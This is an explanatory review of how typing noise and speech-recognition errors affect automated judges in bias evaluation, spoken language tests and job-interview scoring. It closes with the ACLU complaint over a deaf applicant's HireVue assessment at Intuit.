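Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested judges in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*. Each of their prompts described two named people and asked a question about them. In one example, two employees were working a double shift, one of them was exhausted by noon, and the question was who lacked the stamina. The prompt didn't identify the exhausted employee, so a fair response would pick neither. The researchers combined 42 questions with 91 pairs of names to make 3,822 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a response to each, and four judges decided whether the response leaned towards the first person, the second person or neither.

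Ryu and colleagues then damaged the responses in five ways: typing errors, informal spelling, lost punctuation and capitals, a version of the informal spelling with particles such as "lah" and "yaar" from other varieties of English, and a combination of the first three. They applied each at five intensities and compared every judge's verdicts with its own verdicts on the clean text. They consider an intensity of 0.3 the closest to what people really type. For typing errors, that meant changing about 27% of the words, with these results:

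| Judge | All verdicts that changed | Neutral became directional | Directional became neutral | Share of neutral verdicts that became directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | 1.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | 1.4% |

Verdicts from the two older judges, Llama and Qwen3, changed from neutral to directional much more often than the reverse. With the combined noise, Llama's changes to directional outnumbered its changes to neutral on 41 of the 42 questions, so a few odd questions don't explain the pattern. GPT-5.4's changes were about equally common in both directions, and some of them may be ordinary variation between runs. When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice through small language models, 7.5% of the results changed between right and wrong. Variation of that size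 could explain GPT-5.4's split of 30 to 24, but not a split of 240 to 2.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole response to conclude that it is neutral, whereas a single surviving fragment can be enough to suggest that it favours one person. In one of their examples, the response mentioned only one of the two people, and typing errors changed the verdict from neutral to favouring that person. Noise also strengthened Llama's existing bias towards the second person, whom it chose about twice as often as the first on clean text. Under combined noise, 258 of its 288 new directional verdicts favoured the second person. If a judge that gives scores behaves similarly, errors might push its scores towards those it tends to give when unsure.

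The dose-response curve is also less reassuring for judging than for question answering. In Hu and colleagues' tests, accuracy stayed flat until typing errors affected about 12% of the words. In the bias experiment, about the same error rate turned 288 neutral verdicts directional across the four judges. That is nearly half of the 637 turned at full intensity, when 76% of the words had changed. Most of the 288 came from Llama and Qwen3, so a newer judge may have little trouble at such error rates.

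A judge that gave every text the same verdict would have no changed verdicts, so a low rate of changed verdicts does not show that a judge is accurate. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore tests judges with edits that should change the verdict as well as edits that should not.

### Did the noise reveal a bias that was already there?

Ryu and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their result, that the responses really did lean towards one person and the noise helped the judge detect it. They reply that their rules never add, remove or reorder content words, so the noise can't have added evidence of bias. They also note that the effect grows with the amount of damage and is largest in the most fragile judges, as one would expect if the noise made judges worse at reading.

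The second reply is persuasive. If the noise were exposing real bias, the better judges should have found more of it in the clean text, but all four judges called about half or slightly more of the clean responses neutral. The first reply works well for typing errors but less well for informal spelling, because informal spelling adds "lol" and "idk" to the ends of sentences. A "lol" after a careful refusal to choose could sound sarcastic. Heavy typing errors can also hide meaning without removing a word, as when "don't have any information" becomes "donh havf any information". Ryu and colleagues did not ask people whether the damaged texts still meant the same thing.

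They also did not check whether the new verdicts followed a stereotype. For questions about age or disability, the names don't indicate which person the stereotype would target. They showed that noise makes some judges take a side, which is somewhat less than their title suggests.

### Typing errors are not recognition errors

A typing error usually leaves a non-word, such as "stamnaa", so the judge can detect the error. None of the typing rules imitate a recogniser's plausible wrong words, dropped passages or loops. Lost punctuation is the closest match, since some recognisers output no punctuation. It changed the fewest verdicts at an intensity of 0.3.

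It isn't clear whether typing errors or speech recognition errors are worse for a judge. Hu and colleagues compared typing errors with changes meant to imitate dictation, using five small language models on arithmetic, coding and multiple-choice questions. On average, the typing errors lowered accuracy by 3.0%, and six kinds of rewording in the style of speech or dictation software lowered it by 9.7%. But a language model did the rewording, and the most damaging version compressed the question and sometimes changed its meaning. The change most like a recognition error, swapping words for others that sound the same, lowered accuracy by only 0.4%, with at most three swaps per question. The study didn't test a judge on real ASR transcripts.

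### From added noise to real groups of speakers

Using a dose-response curve to predict the score gap between groups assumes that an accent causes the same kinds of errors as background noise, in the same places. Under that assumption, if one group's CER were 0.07 and another's 0.26, the Korean results for Qwen2.5-7B would predict an F1 gap of 0.13.

Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, tested part of that assumption by comparing synthetic Turkish speech with real recordings of the same sentences. One synthetic voice was too easy to recognise, and adding either room echo or noise from MUSAN, the collection that Jung and Choi used, brought its average WER close to that of the real recordings. But this made the synthetic speech worse at predicting which sentences recognisers would find hard, lowering the correlation from 0.48 to about 0.40. Cloning the real speaker's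 voice with another speech generator raised that correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Added noise can therefore match the real error rate but put the errors in different sentences, which matters if a score depends on a few important words.

Accent errors also tend to recur from one answer to the next, while a random burst of noise may affect only one.

The same noise also affects some groups more than others. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests of nine recognisers, noise made one of them worse on Indian accents but not on Canadian ones. When they blanked out 30% of each recording, the ratio of the highest to the lowest ethnic group's WER shrank for all nine, because every group's transcripts became bad. Long silences reversed the gap between English and Indian accents for Whisper-large-v3, raising its WER from 7.7% to 30.4% for English accents and lowering it from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents.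 A test at a single noise level could therefore make the same recogniser look biased against either group, depending on the level.

Added noise is still a good way to compare two judges or find out which words a score depends on, because the researcher knows exactly what changed. It can show that a judge would be unfair if one group's transcripts had more errors of a certain kind, but researchers need real recordings from both groups to find out whether they do. Even a synthetic accent is a weak substitute for those recordings. Whisper-large-v3's WER was 17.1% on the Nigerian-accented voice in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* and 28.9% on 500 recordings of real Nigerian speakers, although the synthetic voice and the real speakers said different things. The paper explicitly makes no claim about fairness to Nigerian speakers, and Jung and Choi's single synthetic voice can't support a claim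 about fairness to any group of Korean speakers.

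## Automatically scored speaking tests

Language tests can supply recordings of real candidates that trained examiners have also marked, which noise experiments lack. They have also used chained evaluators the longest. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL English test, has scored TOEFL practice tests with its SpeechRater software since 2006. McGuire (2025) notes in *Automatic speech recognition for non-native English* that the speaking sections of many standardised online tests now use speech recognition.

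### From a recording to a mark

SpeechRater and Cambridge's Linguaskill marker follow a classic design, which Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) outline in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*. A recogniser first transcribes the candidate's answer. It also outputs each word's start and end times and usually a confidence score, which estimates how likely the word is to have been transcribed correctly.

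Software then computes features from the transcript and the recording. Fluency features, such as words per second and the length of pauses, come from the timings. Vocabulary features include the number of different words. For grammar, a parser labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and the software counts patterns in these labels. Pronunciation features typically compare the recorded sounds with those expected for the words in the transcript, so a wrong word leads to a comparison with the wrong sounds.

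Finally, a scoring model, which is the judge in this chain, combines the features into a mark. Its developers take answers that examiners have already marked and adjust the model to minimise the mean squared error:

MSE = average of (examiner's mark − predicted mark)²

Newer systems don't use the hand-made features. Some developers fine-tune a language model on ASR transcripts, or an audio model on recordings, again using examiners' marks. Others give the transcript to a large language model with instructions but no training on marks, an approach Gao and colleagues describe as still less accurate.

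A trained scoring model can rely too heavily on features that are easy to extract, such as the length of an answer. In recordings from the practice website Speak & Improve, the number of words in the transcript had a correlation of 0.66 with the human marks. Gao and colleagues found that marks from both a text model and an audio model correlated more strongly with answer length than the human marks did. Transcription errors could therefore change a mark without changing the meaning of the answer. Dropped words make an answer look shorter, and loops of repeated text, which Whisper produced for some Indian speakers, make it look longer.

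### Two recognisers, equally accurate marks

Knill, Gales and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of ASR Performance on Free Speaking Language Assessment*, tested how much the recogniser's accuracy matters. They used recordings from BULATS, a business English exam, and two recognisers that were close to the best of the time. They trained the scoring model on 994 candidates and tested it on 226 others, comparing its marks with those of expert examiners:

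| | Less accurate recogniser | More accurate recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 47.5% | 30.4% |
| Correlation with experts, using audio and fluency features | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Using part-of-speech features only | 0.792 | 0.833 |
| Using both | 0.847 | 0.865 |

The extra transcription errors made no difference to the correlation for the basic system, which was built from 33 audio and fluency features. The exam's ordinary examiners had a correlation of 0.848 with the experts, so with either recogniser the software agreed with the experts about as well as the examiners did.

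Transcription errors harmed the grammar-related features more. The part-of-speech features were clearly less useful with the less accurate recogniser, and adding them to the basic system helped only with the more accurate one. But the changes were around 0.01, which could be due to chance with 226 candidates. The more accurate recogniser also made off-topic answers easier to detect. The detection score rose from 0.949 to 0.976 for the kinds of questions and answers used to train the detector, but only from 0.751 to 0.758 when both were new.

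Knill and colleagues designed the basic system to tolerate transcription errors. Its timing features depend little on which words the recogniser outputs. If it replaces "pen" with "pin", the transcript still has one short word at the same point in the recording. They also retrained the scoring model on each recogniser's own transcripts, so the model could learn what a good candidate's transcript looks like with that recogniser's usual errors.

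The errors may even have helped the scoring. The more accurate recogniser's WER was 43.7% for candidates at A1, the lowest level on the European scale of language ability, and fell steadily to 21.2% at the top levels. A garbled transcript is therefore a sign of a weak speaker, and a scoring model trained on such transcripts can learn to use that sign to predict scores. This works for a typical candidate but would be unfair to a good speaker whose accent the recogniser handles badly.

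A large language model that marks transcripts from written instructions has neither protection, because it relies on the words and hasn't been trained on the recogniser's typical errors. The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence that such a judge would tolerate a WER of 47.5%. Knill and colleagues also didn't report marks by first language, and two sets of marks can correlate equally well with the experts' marks but differ for individual candidates.

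Transcription errors affected feedback to learners more than they affected marks. The more accurate recogniser misrecognised 29% of mispronounced words and 33% of words with grammatical errors, compared with 23% of all words. Software that treats the recogniser's errors as the learner's will give confusing advice. Restricting feedback to words with a confidence score of at least 0.9 reduced the rates to 7.3% and 6.3%. But the published counts imply that this also excluded about half of the mispronounced words, which learners most need feedback on.

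### Test takers with speech impairments

More transcription errors do not necessarily mean lower marks. Loukina and Buzick (2017), in *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments for Test Takers*, compared SpeechRater's scores with human scores on six TOEFL speaking answers per person. They studied people with documented speech or hearing impairments who received special arrangements, and people whose answers the human raters had referred to a scoring leader for signs of a speech impairment. SpeechRater tended to give both groups higher scores than the human raters did. In a smaller subsample, these groups also had a higher WER than the control group, and Loukina and Buzick suggested that the recogniser contributed to the difference between SpeechRater's scores and the human scores.

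The difference may have arisen because the human raters lowered their scores for speech that was hard to understand, while the recogniser turned it into ordinary words, leaving the scoring model little sign of the difficulty. But the human raters may also have been too harsh, in which case SpeechRater's scores could be closer to the scores these test takers deserved. Running SpeechRater on reference transcripts of the same answers would show how much of the difference came from the recogniser.

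### When a better recogniser makes a worse evaluator

A speech recogniser can correct a learner's grammar, which removes evidence that a language test needs. In an example from *LearnerVoice* (2024), a collection of learners' speech, a learner says "I seems to be affected" and the recogniser outputs "I seem to be affected". *LearnerVoice* treats such corrections as a separate category of transcription error.

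Kopparapu, Bhat and Panda (2024), in *Spoken Grammar Assessment Using LLM*, explain these repairs using the formula by which many recognisers choose between possible transcripts:

total = log P(words given the sound) + γ × log P(words)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, the second measures how likely the wording is, and γ sets the weight of the second. Suppose γ is 0.5 and "I seems" scores −2 for sound and −9 for wording, while "I seem" scores −3 and −5. The totals are −6.5 and −5.5, so the recogniser outputs "I seem", although "I seems" fits the sound better. Whisper has no separate language model, but it was trained on mostly grammatical transcripts, so it also tends to output grammatical wording.

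Kopparapu and colleagues recorded a sentence with every combination of several right and wrong options, such as "It was" and "It am". Whisper transcribed 46% of 137 usable recordings exactly. They also trained another recogniser's language model on all the combinations, and that recogniser transcribed 84.7% exactly. Not all of Whisper's errors corrected the speaker's mistakes. In one recording, it kept "It am" but changed "into central Bangalore" to "in central Bangalore". In another, it changed the correct "a late afternoon" to "the late afternoon".

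Students then read out a paragraph, choosing the grammatical option at certain points, and a linguist marked the recordings. Across the 16 students in the results, marks based on Whisper's transcripts were wrong by 20 points in total, against 3 points with the custom recogniser. Whisper's errors lowered ten students' marks by 14 points in total and raised three students' marks by 6. Silent repair would only have raised marks, so it can't have been the only problem. The mark was the number of correct choices in the transcript, so any change to a correctly chosen word could lower it by a point. The custom recogniser is a limited remedy because it works only if what a student might say is specified in advance.

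WER is a poor measure of how often a recogniser silently corrects learners' mistakes, because those mistakes make up a small share of their words. For *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024) collected English speech from 327 children in Swiss schools. Annotators marked 14,396 of the 485,770 words, or 3%, as mistakes or German words. A recogniser that replaced all of these and got everything else right would have a WER of only 3%.

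Michot and colleagues therefore count errors only on the marked words. Their measure is (S + D) / N, where N is the number of marked words, S is the number of those the recogniser substituted, and D is the number it deleted. They call this an error preservation rate, although a lower value means that the recogniser preserved more of the learners' mistakes. They compared seven existing recognisers with one they had trained further on the children's speech, and theirs preserved far more of the mistakes.

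### The least accurate recogniser caught the most mispronunciations

The January 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which language models compared set sentences with transcripts of learners reading them, shows the same problem with pronunciation. The drop in detected mispronunciations from the small to the large version of Whisper is part of a pattern across all five recognisers they tested. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, where F1 combines the share of mispronounced words it caught with the share of its reports that were right:

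| Recogniser | WER | Mispronounced words caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec2 Base | 16.4% | 17.8% | 26.8% |
| Whisper Small | 10.5% | 12.1% | 19.7% |
| Wav2vec2 Large | 8.4% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Whisper Medium | 8.2% | 10.2% | 17.0% |
| Whisper Large | 6.4% | 8.4% | 14.5% |

The speech recognisers with lower word error rates produced lower F1 scores. Their order was the same when Mistral-7B was the judge, with an F1 of 12.1% for Wav2vec2 Base and 6.4% for Whisper Large. Liu and colleagues suggest that Wav2vec2 Base produced the highest F1 partly because it has no decoder that favours likely wording.

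An alternative explanation is that an inaccurate recogniser causes more words to be reported as mispronounced, and some of those reports are right by chance. With Llama, Wav2vec2 Base led to about twice as many reports as Whisper Large, and the share that were right was nearly the same, at 53.8% and 52.8%. The additional reports were therefore about as reliable as the others, but only about half were right, and some of those were probably right by chance.

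Even the best chain in this test missed 82% of the mispronounced words, so none was good enough to use. The test also covered only sentences read aloud, where the judge can compare the transcript with the sentence the learner was given. In free speech, there would be no given sentence to compare it with.

A lower WER helps the judge when the reference transcripts contain what the speaker actually said, including mistakes. In the BULATS study, the more accurate recogniser was also better for the grammar-related features. Its developers had trained it on transcripts of learners taking the exam, so the wording it treated as likely included learners' mistakes. *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* (2023) reports a similar benefit for Whisper. Without extra training, Whisper output only 15.4% of certain types of word that matter for language assessment. Training on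 17 hours of learners' test answers reduced its WER from 16.4% to 8.1%, almost entirely because it dropped fewer words. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also describes training Whisper to keep hesitations.

Retraining the scoring model can hide the damage from silent repair, in which the recogniser corrects speakers' grammar. If transcripts no longer contain grammar mistakes, grammar features stop predicting examiners' marks, and the model learns to rely more on fluency. Its marks might still be fairly accurate on average, but they would be too high for people who speak quickly and ungrammatically and too low for people who speak slowly and correctly. A language model working from written instructions would be more likely to give everyone credit for the recogniser's grammar.

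### Ten Asian groups, and too few people in each

A recogniser's difficulty with an accent can also affect the mark through its confidence scores, even if every word in the transcript is right. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) builds a fluency score from five measures. Four come from word timings, such as the share of time spent in silence and the number of words between pauses. The fifth is the recogniser's average confidence, used as a stand-in for how intelligible the speaker is.

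Uehara combined this score with a language model's fluency rating and tested the result on 130 speeches by learners from ten Asian backgrounds. The combined score had a correlation of 0.818 with the average rating from about 80 trained raters, higher than the mean correlation of 0.62 between individual raters and that average.

Accuracy within the groups is much less certain. For the five-measure score, the correlation was 0.94 for the 19 Thai speakers and 0.40 for the 20 Taiwanese speakers, but the 95% confidence interval for the Taiwanese group ran from −0.16 to 0.85. The groups from Hong Kong, Malaysia, Pakistan and the Philippines had four speakers each, too few for a stable estimate. Uehara warns that the groups are too small to show whether the system is fair to them. Uehara also warns that word timings and confidence scores become less accurate for beginners with strong accents, possibly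 more so for some first languages than others.

By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.76 measured on 20 people has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.90. An interval of about 0.66 to 0.84 would require about 90 people in each group. Even with that many people, a correlation would not reveal a shift that affects everyone in a group equally. If the system took two points off every Thai speaker's score, the correlation within that group would still be 0.94. A fairness test therefore also needs the average difference between the system's scores and the human scores in each group.

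### Switching models when the transcript looks unreliable

If a bad transcript makes its grammar features unreliable, the scoring system can ignore them. *Computer-Implemented Systems and Methods for Estimating Word Accuracy for Automatic Speech Recognition*, an ETS patent by Yoon, Chen and Zechner (2017), describes a way to do this.

The system has no reference transcript for a new answer, so it has to estimate how accurate its own transcript is. It uses the recogniser's confidence scores and timing measures such as speaking rate and the length of silences, and can also use properties of the sound such as background noise. A statistical model trained to relate these measures to transcription accuracy then estimates the share of words transcribed correctly.

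If the estimate reaches a threshold, the preferred scoring model marks the answer, using features such as range of vocabulary, correct grammar and whether the answer stays on topic. If the estimate is lower, an alternate model marks it. According to ETS's patent, the alternate model can use fewer of these content features or only features such as pace and pauses, or a human can mark the answer instead.

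The BULATS results support the basic idea, since audio and fluency features worked equally well with both recognisers, while part-of-speech features did not. But switching disadvantages a group if the recogniser is less accurate for it, because more of its candidates lose the chance to show their vocabulary and grammar.

Suppose some candidates deserve a 70 because their vocabulary and grammar are excellent, while a typical candidate with the same pace and pauses deserves a 60. The preferred model gives them 70, and the alternate model, which uses only pace and pauses, gives them 60. If the system uses the alternate model for 10% of these candidates in group A and 40% in group B, their average marks are 69 in group A and 66 in group B, although their speech is equally good. Candidates with the same pace and pauses who deserve a 50 are marked too high, averaging 51 in group A and 54 in group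 B. The two errors could cancel in the overall averages, so comparing those averages might reveal no problem even though group B's best candidates lose marks.

Weaker speakers would probably be switched more often even if accents played no part. In the Speak & Improve recordings, average confidence correlated with human marks at 0.66, about as strongly as the number of words did. A confidence threshold would therefore mostly affect candidates with low marks, and any difference in switching rates between groups could come from ability as well as accent. An operator could separate the two by comparing the groups' rates among candidates who received the same mark from human examiners.

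The threshold also offers little protection against silent repair. A recogniser may well assign high confidence to "I seem to be affected", because the phrase is common and sounds close to what the speaker said. The transcript would then go to the preferred model, which would count the grammar as correct.

Sending the doubtful answers to human examiners avoids most of these problems, because an examiner can listen for the grammar and vocabulary that were lost in transcription. This costs more, and the system would still have to identify which answers to send.

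## Automatically scored job interviews

In an automated video interview, candidates record answers to set questions and software scores them. Many Fortune 100 companies use such a system from the vendor HireVue, Koenecke said in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). The models in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, by Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, used candidates' words, way of speaking and nonverbal behaviour to estimate personality traits in 1,073 mock interviews. Scoring systems usually get the words from a speech recogniser, and recognisers make more errors for some groups of candidates than for others.

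Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, directly tested whether those errors affect interview scores. They used two samples of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, and obtained five transcripts of each interview, one from human transcribers and four from different speech recognisers. They then trained and tested models on each kind of transcript to score several qualities. They compared native speakers with people who speak English as a second language, white people with people of colour, white people with Black people, and men with women.

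All five transcripts come from the same recordings, so differences in microphones or in what people said can't explain a difference between the models' scores. However, Hickman and colleagues trained separate models for each kind of transcript, so the judge changed along with the transcript. The transcription effect defined earlier keeps the judge fixed. Their experiment therefore covers the realistic case of an employer building a scoring system around a recogniser, but doesn't show what happens when an employer uses a new recogniser with an existing judge.

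### Two tests for measurement bias

A test has measurement bias if people from two groups who deserve the same score systematically get different ones. A difference between the groups' average scores doesn't show that a test is biased. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of height, where an accurate measure shows that men are taller on average. To detect measurement bias, researchers need a trusted score for comparison, which for interviews usually means ratings by trained people.

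Hickman and colleagues first calculated the correlation between the model's scores and the observed ratings separately for each group. They call a difference between groups a differential convergent correlation. If the correlation were 0.66 for white candidates and 0.50 for Black candidates, the model's scores would account for 44% of the variance in the white candidates' ratings but only 25% in the Black candidates', so they would be worse at identifying which Black candidates did well. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* reports an average correlation of 0.66 between automated scores and human ratings, and of 0.72 between the automated scores of the same people on two occasions.

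A correlation can't detect a shift that affects a whole group equally, so the second test compares averages. For each set of scores, take the difference between two groups' means and divide it by the standard deviation. The shift is then

shift = gap in the model's scores − gap in the human ratings

A shift of zero would seem to mean that the model treats the groups as the human raters did, but random error complicates this. If a model's scores correlate at 0.66 with the ratings in both groups and contain no bias, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations in the ratings shrinks to 0.66 × 0.30, or about 0.20, in the model's scores. Noise spreads the scores out, so the same difference in quality is smaller relative to the spread. Transcription errors could then widen the gap again, as in these invented figures:

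| Scores | Gap between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.30 |
| Model using human transcripts | 0.20 |
| Model using ASR transcripts | 0.30 |

Switching from human to ASR transcripts added 0.10 to the model's gap. The model that uses ASR transcripts matches the human gap exactly, so someone who compared only those two rows would find no bias. Researchers can see the increase only if they also have human transcripts, which is why the fifth transcript in Hickman and colleagues' design is useful.

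### A transcription gap without a scoring gap

The commercial speech recognisers showed statistically significant bias in nearly all comparisons, and its size varied by service. But Hickman and colleagues found no meaningful measurement bias in the interview scores, in either the correlations or the means.

A moderate loss of accuracy for a small group could go unnoticed in samples of this size. Suppose 50 of the 414 people in the smaller sample belonged to one group, and the correlation for everyone else was 0.66. By a standard approximation, the group's correlation would have to fall to about 0.45 before the difference was statistically significant. Even if the larger sample were split into two equal groups, with one group's correlation at 0.66, the other's would have to fall to about 0.58.

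The comparison of means can be much more precise because the same people are scored from both human and ASR transcripts. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.95, and the smaller sample had two equal groups, a change of about 0.06 standard deviations in the gap between the groups would be significant. Large shifts in the means are therefore unlikely, at least for the larger groups.

A shift in average scores that looks negligible in a research article can still affect hiring. If an employer invites the top 20% of candidates to the next round, lowering one group's scores by 0.1 standard deviations reduces that group's pass rate from 20% to about 17%. At a large employer, a fair number of applicants could lose interviews as a result.

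The human ratings are another limitation. Booth and colleagues warn that a model trained on ratings affected by the raters' own prejudices is likely to reproduce those prejudices. If raters marked people down for an accent, a model that did the same would pass both tests. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that transcription errors added little bias to whatever was already in the ratings.

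*Developing and validating automated scoring for an audio constructed response simulation* gives some support from another hiring test, in which applicants speak their answers. A speech recogniser transcribes the answers, and BERT, a small language model that the developers trained for scoring, scores the transcripts. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.66 to 0.74, and the differences between groups were similar to those in the human scores. These results would be expected if transcription errors did little harm, but the group differences could also be similar because errors cancel, as in the table above.

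### Why the errors may not have reached the scores

Hickman and colleagues found that the scores changed little, but their comparison doesn't show why. The explanations below are inferences from how scoring models work and from other studies.

The first is retraining. Suppose a model trained on human transcripts gives candidates 10 points for each percentage point of their words that are about teamwork. These words make up 4% of what candidates say in both groups, but a recogniser replaces 10% of group A's words and 20% of group B's with unrelated words. The share of teamwork words falls to 3.6% for group A and 3.2% for group B, so group A loses 4 points and group B loses 8.

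A model trained on the ASR transcripts can learn to correct for everyone's count being too low. If the groups are the same size, it can add the average loss of 6 points back to every score, which leaves group A 2 points too high and group B 2 points too low. The scores are then right on average, but the gap between the groups is still 4 points.

Retraining closes that gap only if the model learns something more, such as giving less weight to teamwork words and more to features that the recogniser preserves for everyone. It might also learn not to penalise garbled transcripts, if candidates who had them were rated as highly as others. In the BULATS speaking exam, garbled transcripts went with low marks because weaker speakers of English were harder to transcribe. In an interview, an accent may have little to do with the rating, in which case training would not teach the model to link garbled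 transcripts with low ratings.

Long answers also help, because random errors average out. In the example, chance typically moves a group B candidate's share of teamwork words by about 0.8 percentage points in a 100-word answer but only about 0.25 points in a 1,000-word one. This would protect the correlation with human ratings. It would not bring the group means closer together, because the 0.4-point difference between them is the same at any length. Averaging can therefore explain Hickman and colleagues' result for the correlation but not for the means.

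Another possibility is that recognisers mostly get the important words right. If "team" and "together" survive in both groups' transcripts, errors elsewhere won't change the count of those words or affect the correlations and means. Harrington and colleagues found that errors often affected proper nouns and pronouns, and warned that this could have serious consequences in a police investigation. Misspelling an employer's name probably matters much less to an interview score. Pronoun errors could matter more, since changing "I reorganised the rota" to "he reorganised the rota" attributes the candidate's work to someone else. That change would barely affect the score from a model that counts kinds of words, but a judge that reads for meaning might give the candidate no credit for the work.

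Further experiments could distinguish these explanations:

- Train a model on human transcripts and test it on ASR transcripts. If a gap appears, retraining was removing it.
- Cut every answer to its first 100 words. If the correlation falls much more for the group with more errors, the length of the answers was protecting it.
- Correct only the words that carry the most weight in the model. If the scores hardly change, those words were already mostly right, or the errors in them did little harm.

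By contrast, in the study of tutors' speech described earlier, switching to ASR transcripts hid the Black tutors' advantage. Software that classifies teaching talk usually labels short remarks one by one, so a wrong word can change a whole label. An interview score combines many sentences, which may partly explain the difference.

Correcting a transcript may also fail to remove a bias, because the bias can come from the judge. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) compares how the same abusive-speech classifiers performed on ASR transcripts and on transcripts corrected by annotators. The corrections improved overall accuracy but barely changed how often the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless speech that mentioned a social group. The researchers concluded that better transcription was unlikely to be a productive way to reduce this bias. The study looked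 at bias against the people mentioned, not the people speaking, so it provides little evidence about accents. Still, an employer who finds a gap in interview scores shouldn't assume that a better recogniser will fix it.

### Judges without training on interview transcripts

An employer can now give an interview transcript and written instructions to a general language model instead of training a model on scored interviews. Hickman and colleagues' result, like the BULATS result, may not apply to such a judge, because it hasn't learned the recogniser's typical errors. If the instructions ask it to rate clear communication, the judge may mistake the recogniser's errors for the candidate's.

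People make a similar mistake. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that people rated both the speaker and the content lower when subtitles contained recognition errors. The errors alone were enough to lower ratings, since this happened for every speaker in the experiment. A group whose speech is transcribed with more errors is likely to be marked down more.

A good language model might still do better than the models in the interview study, because it can often work out the intended word from context, which a model that counts words can't do. The newer judges in the experiments with typing errors also changed few of their verdicts. But the interview study gives no estimate for this kind of judge. To get one, an employer would have to run the same language model on human and ASR transcripts of the same interviews.

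Such a test would still miss biases unrelated to transcription. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) gave language models interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. The models consistently gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hirability and related traits. As with height, a gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the two sets of answers may have differed in quality. But if the models were marking down Indian English, even perfect transcripts wouldn't fix the problem.

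### Speakers with very high error rates

Hickman and colleagues' result also can't be extended to people for whom speech recognisers make far more errors than for anyone in the groups they compared. According to *Complaint of Discrimination*, which the American Civil Liberties Union wrote for a deaf employee, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that several recognisers made ten times as many errors for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got about half their words wrong.

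At that rate, little of the meaning may survive. If each word has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 59% of five-word phrases are transcribed correctly, compared with only 3% if the chance is 50%. Real errors come in clusters, so some longer passages would probably survive, but a judge would still have far less information. Averaging scores cannot restore an achievement that is missing from the transcript.

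Retraining is unlikely to help these speakers much either. A training set of 1,000 interviews may include only ten with deaf people, and a model can fit the other 990 well while getting all ten wrong. These errors would hardly affect the model's average accuracy, or any comparison between men and women or between white and Black candidates. An employer has to test a scoring system on deaf candidates to find out whether it works for them.

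### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On March 19, 2025, the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, the legal organisation Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed a complaint against HireVue and the financial software company Intuit (Public Justice, 2025). They filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. The employee, D.K., is a Pawnee woman who is deaf and speaks with a deaf accent.

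According to the ACLU, D.K. had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons, the last three supporting a team of about 400 tax associates, and had received a bonus every year. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to complete an assessment on HireVue's platform, which had about a dozen video questions as well as multiple-choice and essay questions. It rejected her in August. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

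For transcription errors to have cost D.K. the promotion, several things must all be true. The complaint offers different evidence for each:

| What must be true | Evidence in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Software transcribed and scored her answers | HireVue's platform can do this, and D.K. believed that its automated analysis had produced the feedback email |
| Her transcript contained many errors | Research on other recognisers and other deaf speakers |
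| The errors lowered her score | An argument that this was likely |
| The low score led to the rejection | The feedback about her communication |

The complaint doesn't include D.K.'s transcript or her score. She asked for her personnel file in October 2024, but the ACLU says Intuit had shared only minimal documents by the time of the filing. The evidence about speech recognisers makes the ACLU's account plausible if software scored her speech, but it can't show whether software scored it.

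HireVue denies this. Its chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was without merit, that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment," and that HireVue's AI had played no part in this interview. Intuit also called the allegations meritless and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the case isn't an example of a chained evaluator. The transcription records and any automated score would show whether he is, but neither company has made them public.

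The ACLU also alleges a problem with the captions D.K. used during the interview, which is separate from how her answers were scored. D.K. had asked for a human captioner so that she could follow the spoken instructions and questions. Intuit told her that HireVue's software had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on and had to use the automatic captions in Google's Chrome browser, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. If captions get a question wrong, a candidate may give a poor answer to the question that was actually asked. A human judge watching the original video would then mark the answer down too, and comparing ASR and reference transcripts of the answer would not reveal the cause.

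The complaint also describes an earlier evaluation at Intuit, which offers more direct evidence of a transcription effect. When D.K. was answering customers' calls, Intuit's software measured how closely she followed her scripts, and her score was unexpectedly low. According to the complaint, she learned after a meeting with her manager that the software was missing some of her words because of her accent and reporting departures from the script that she hadn't made. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat.

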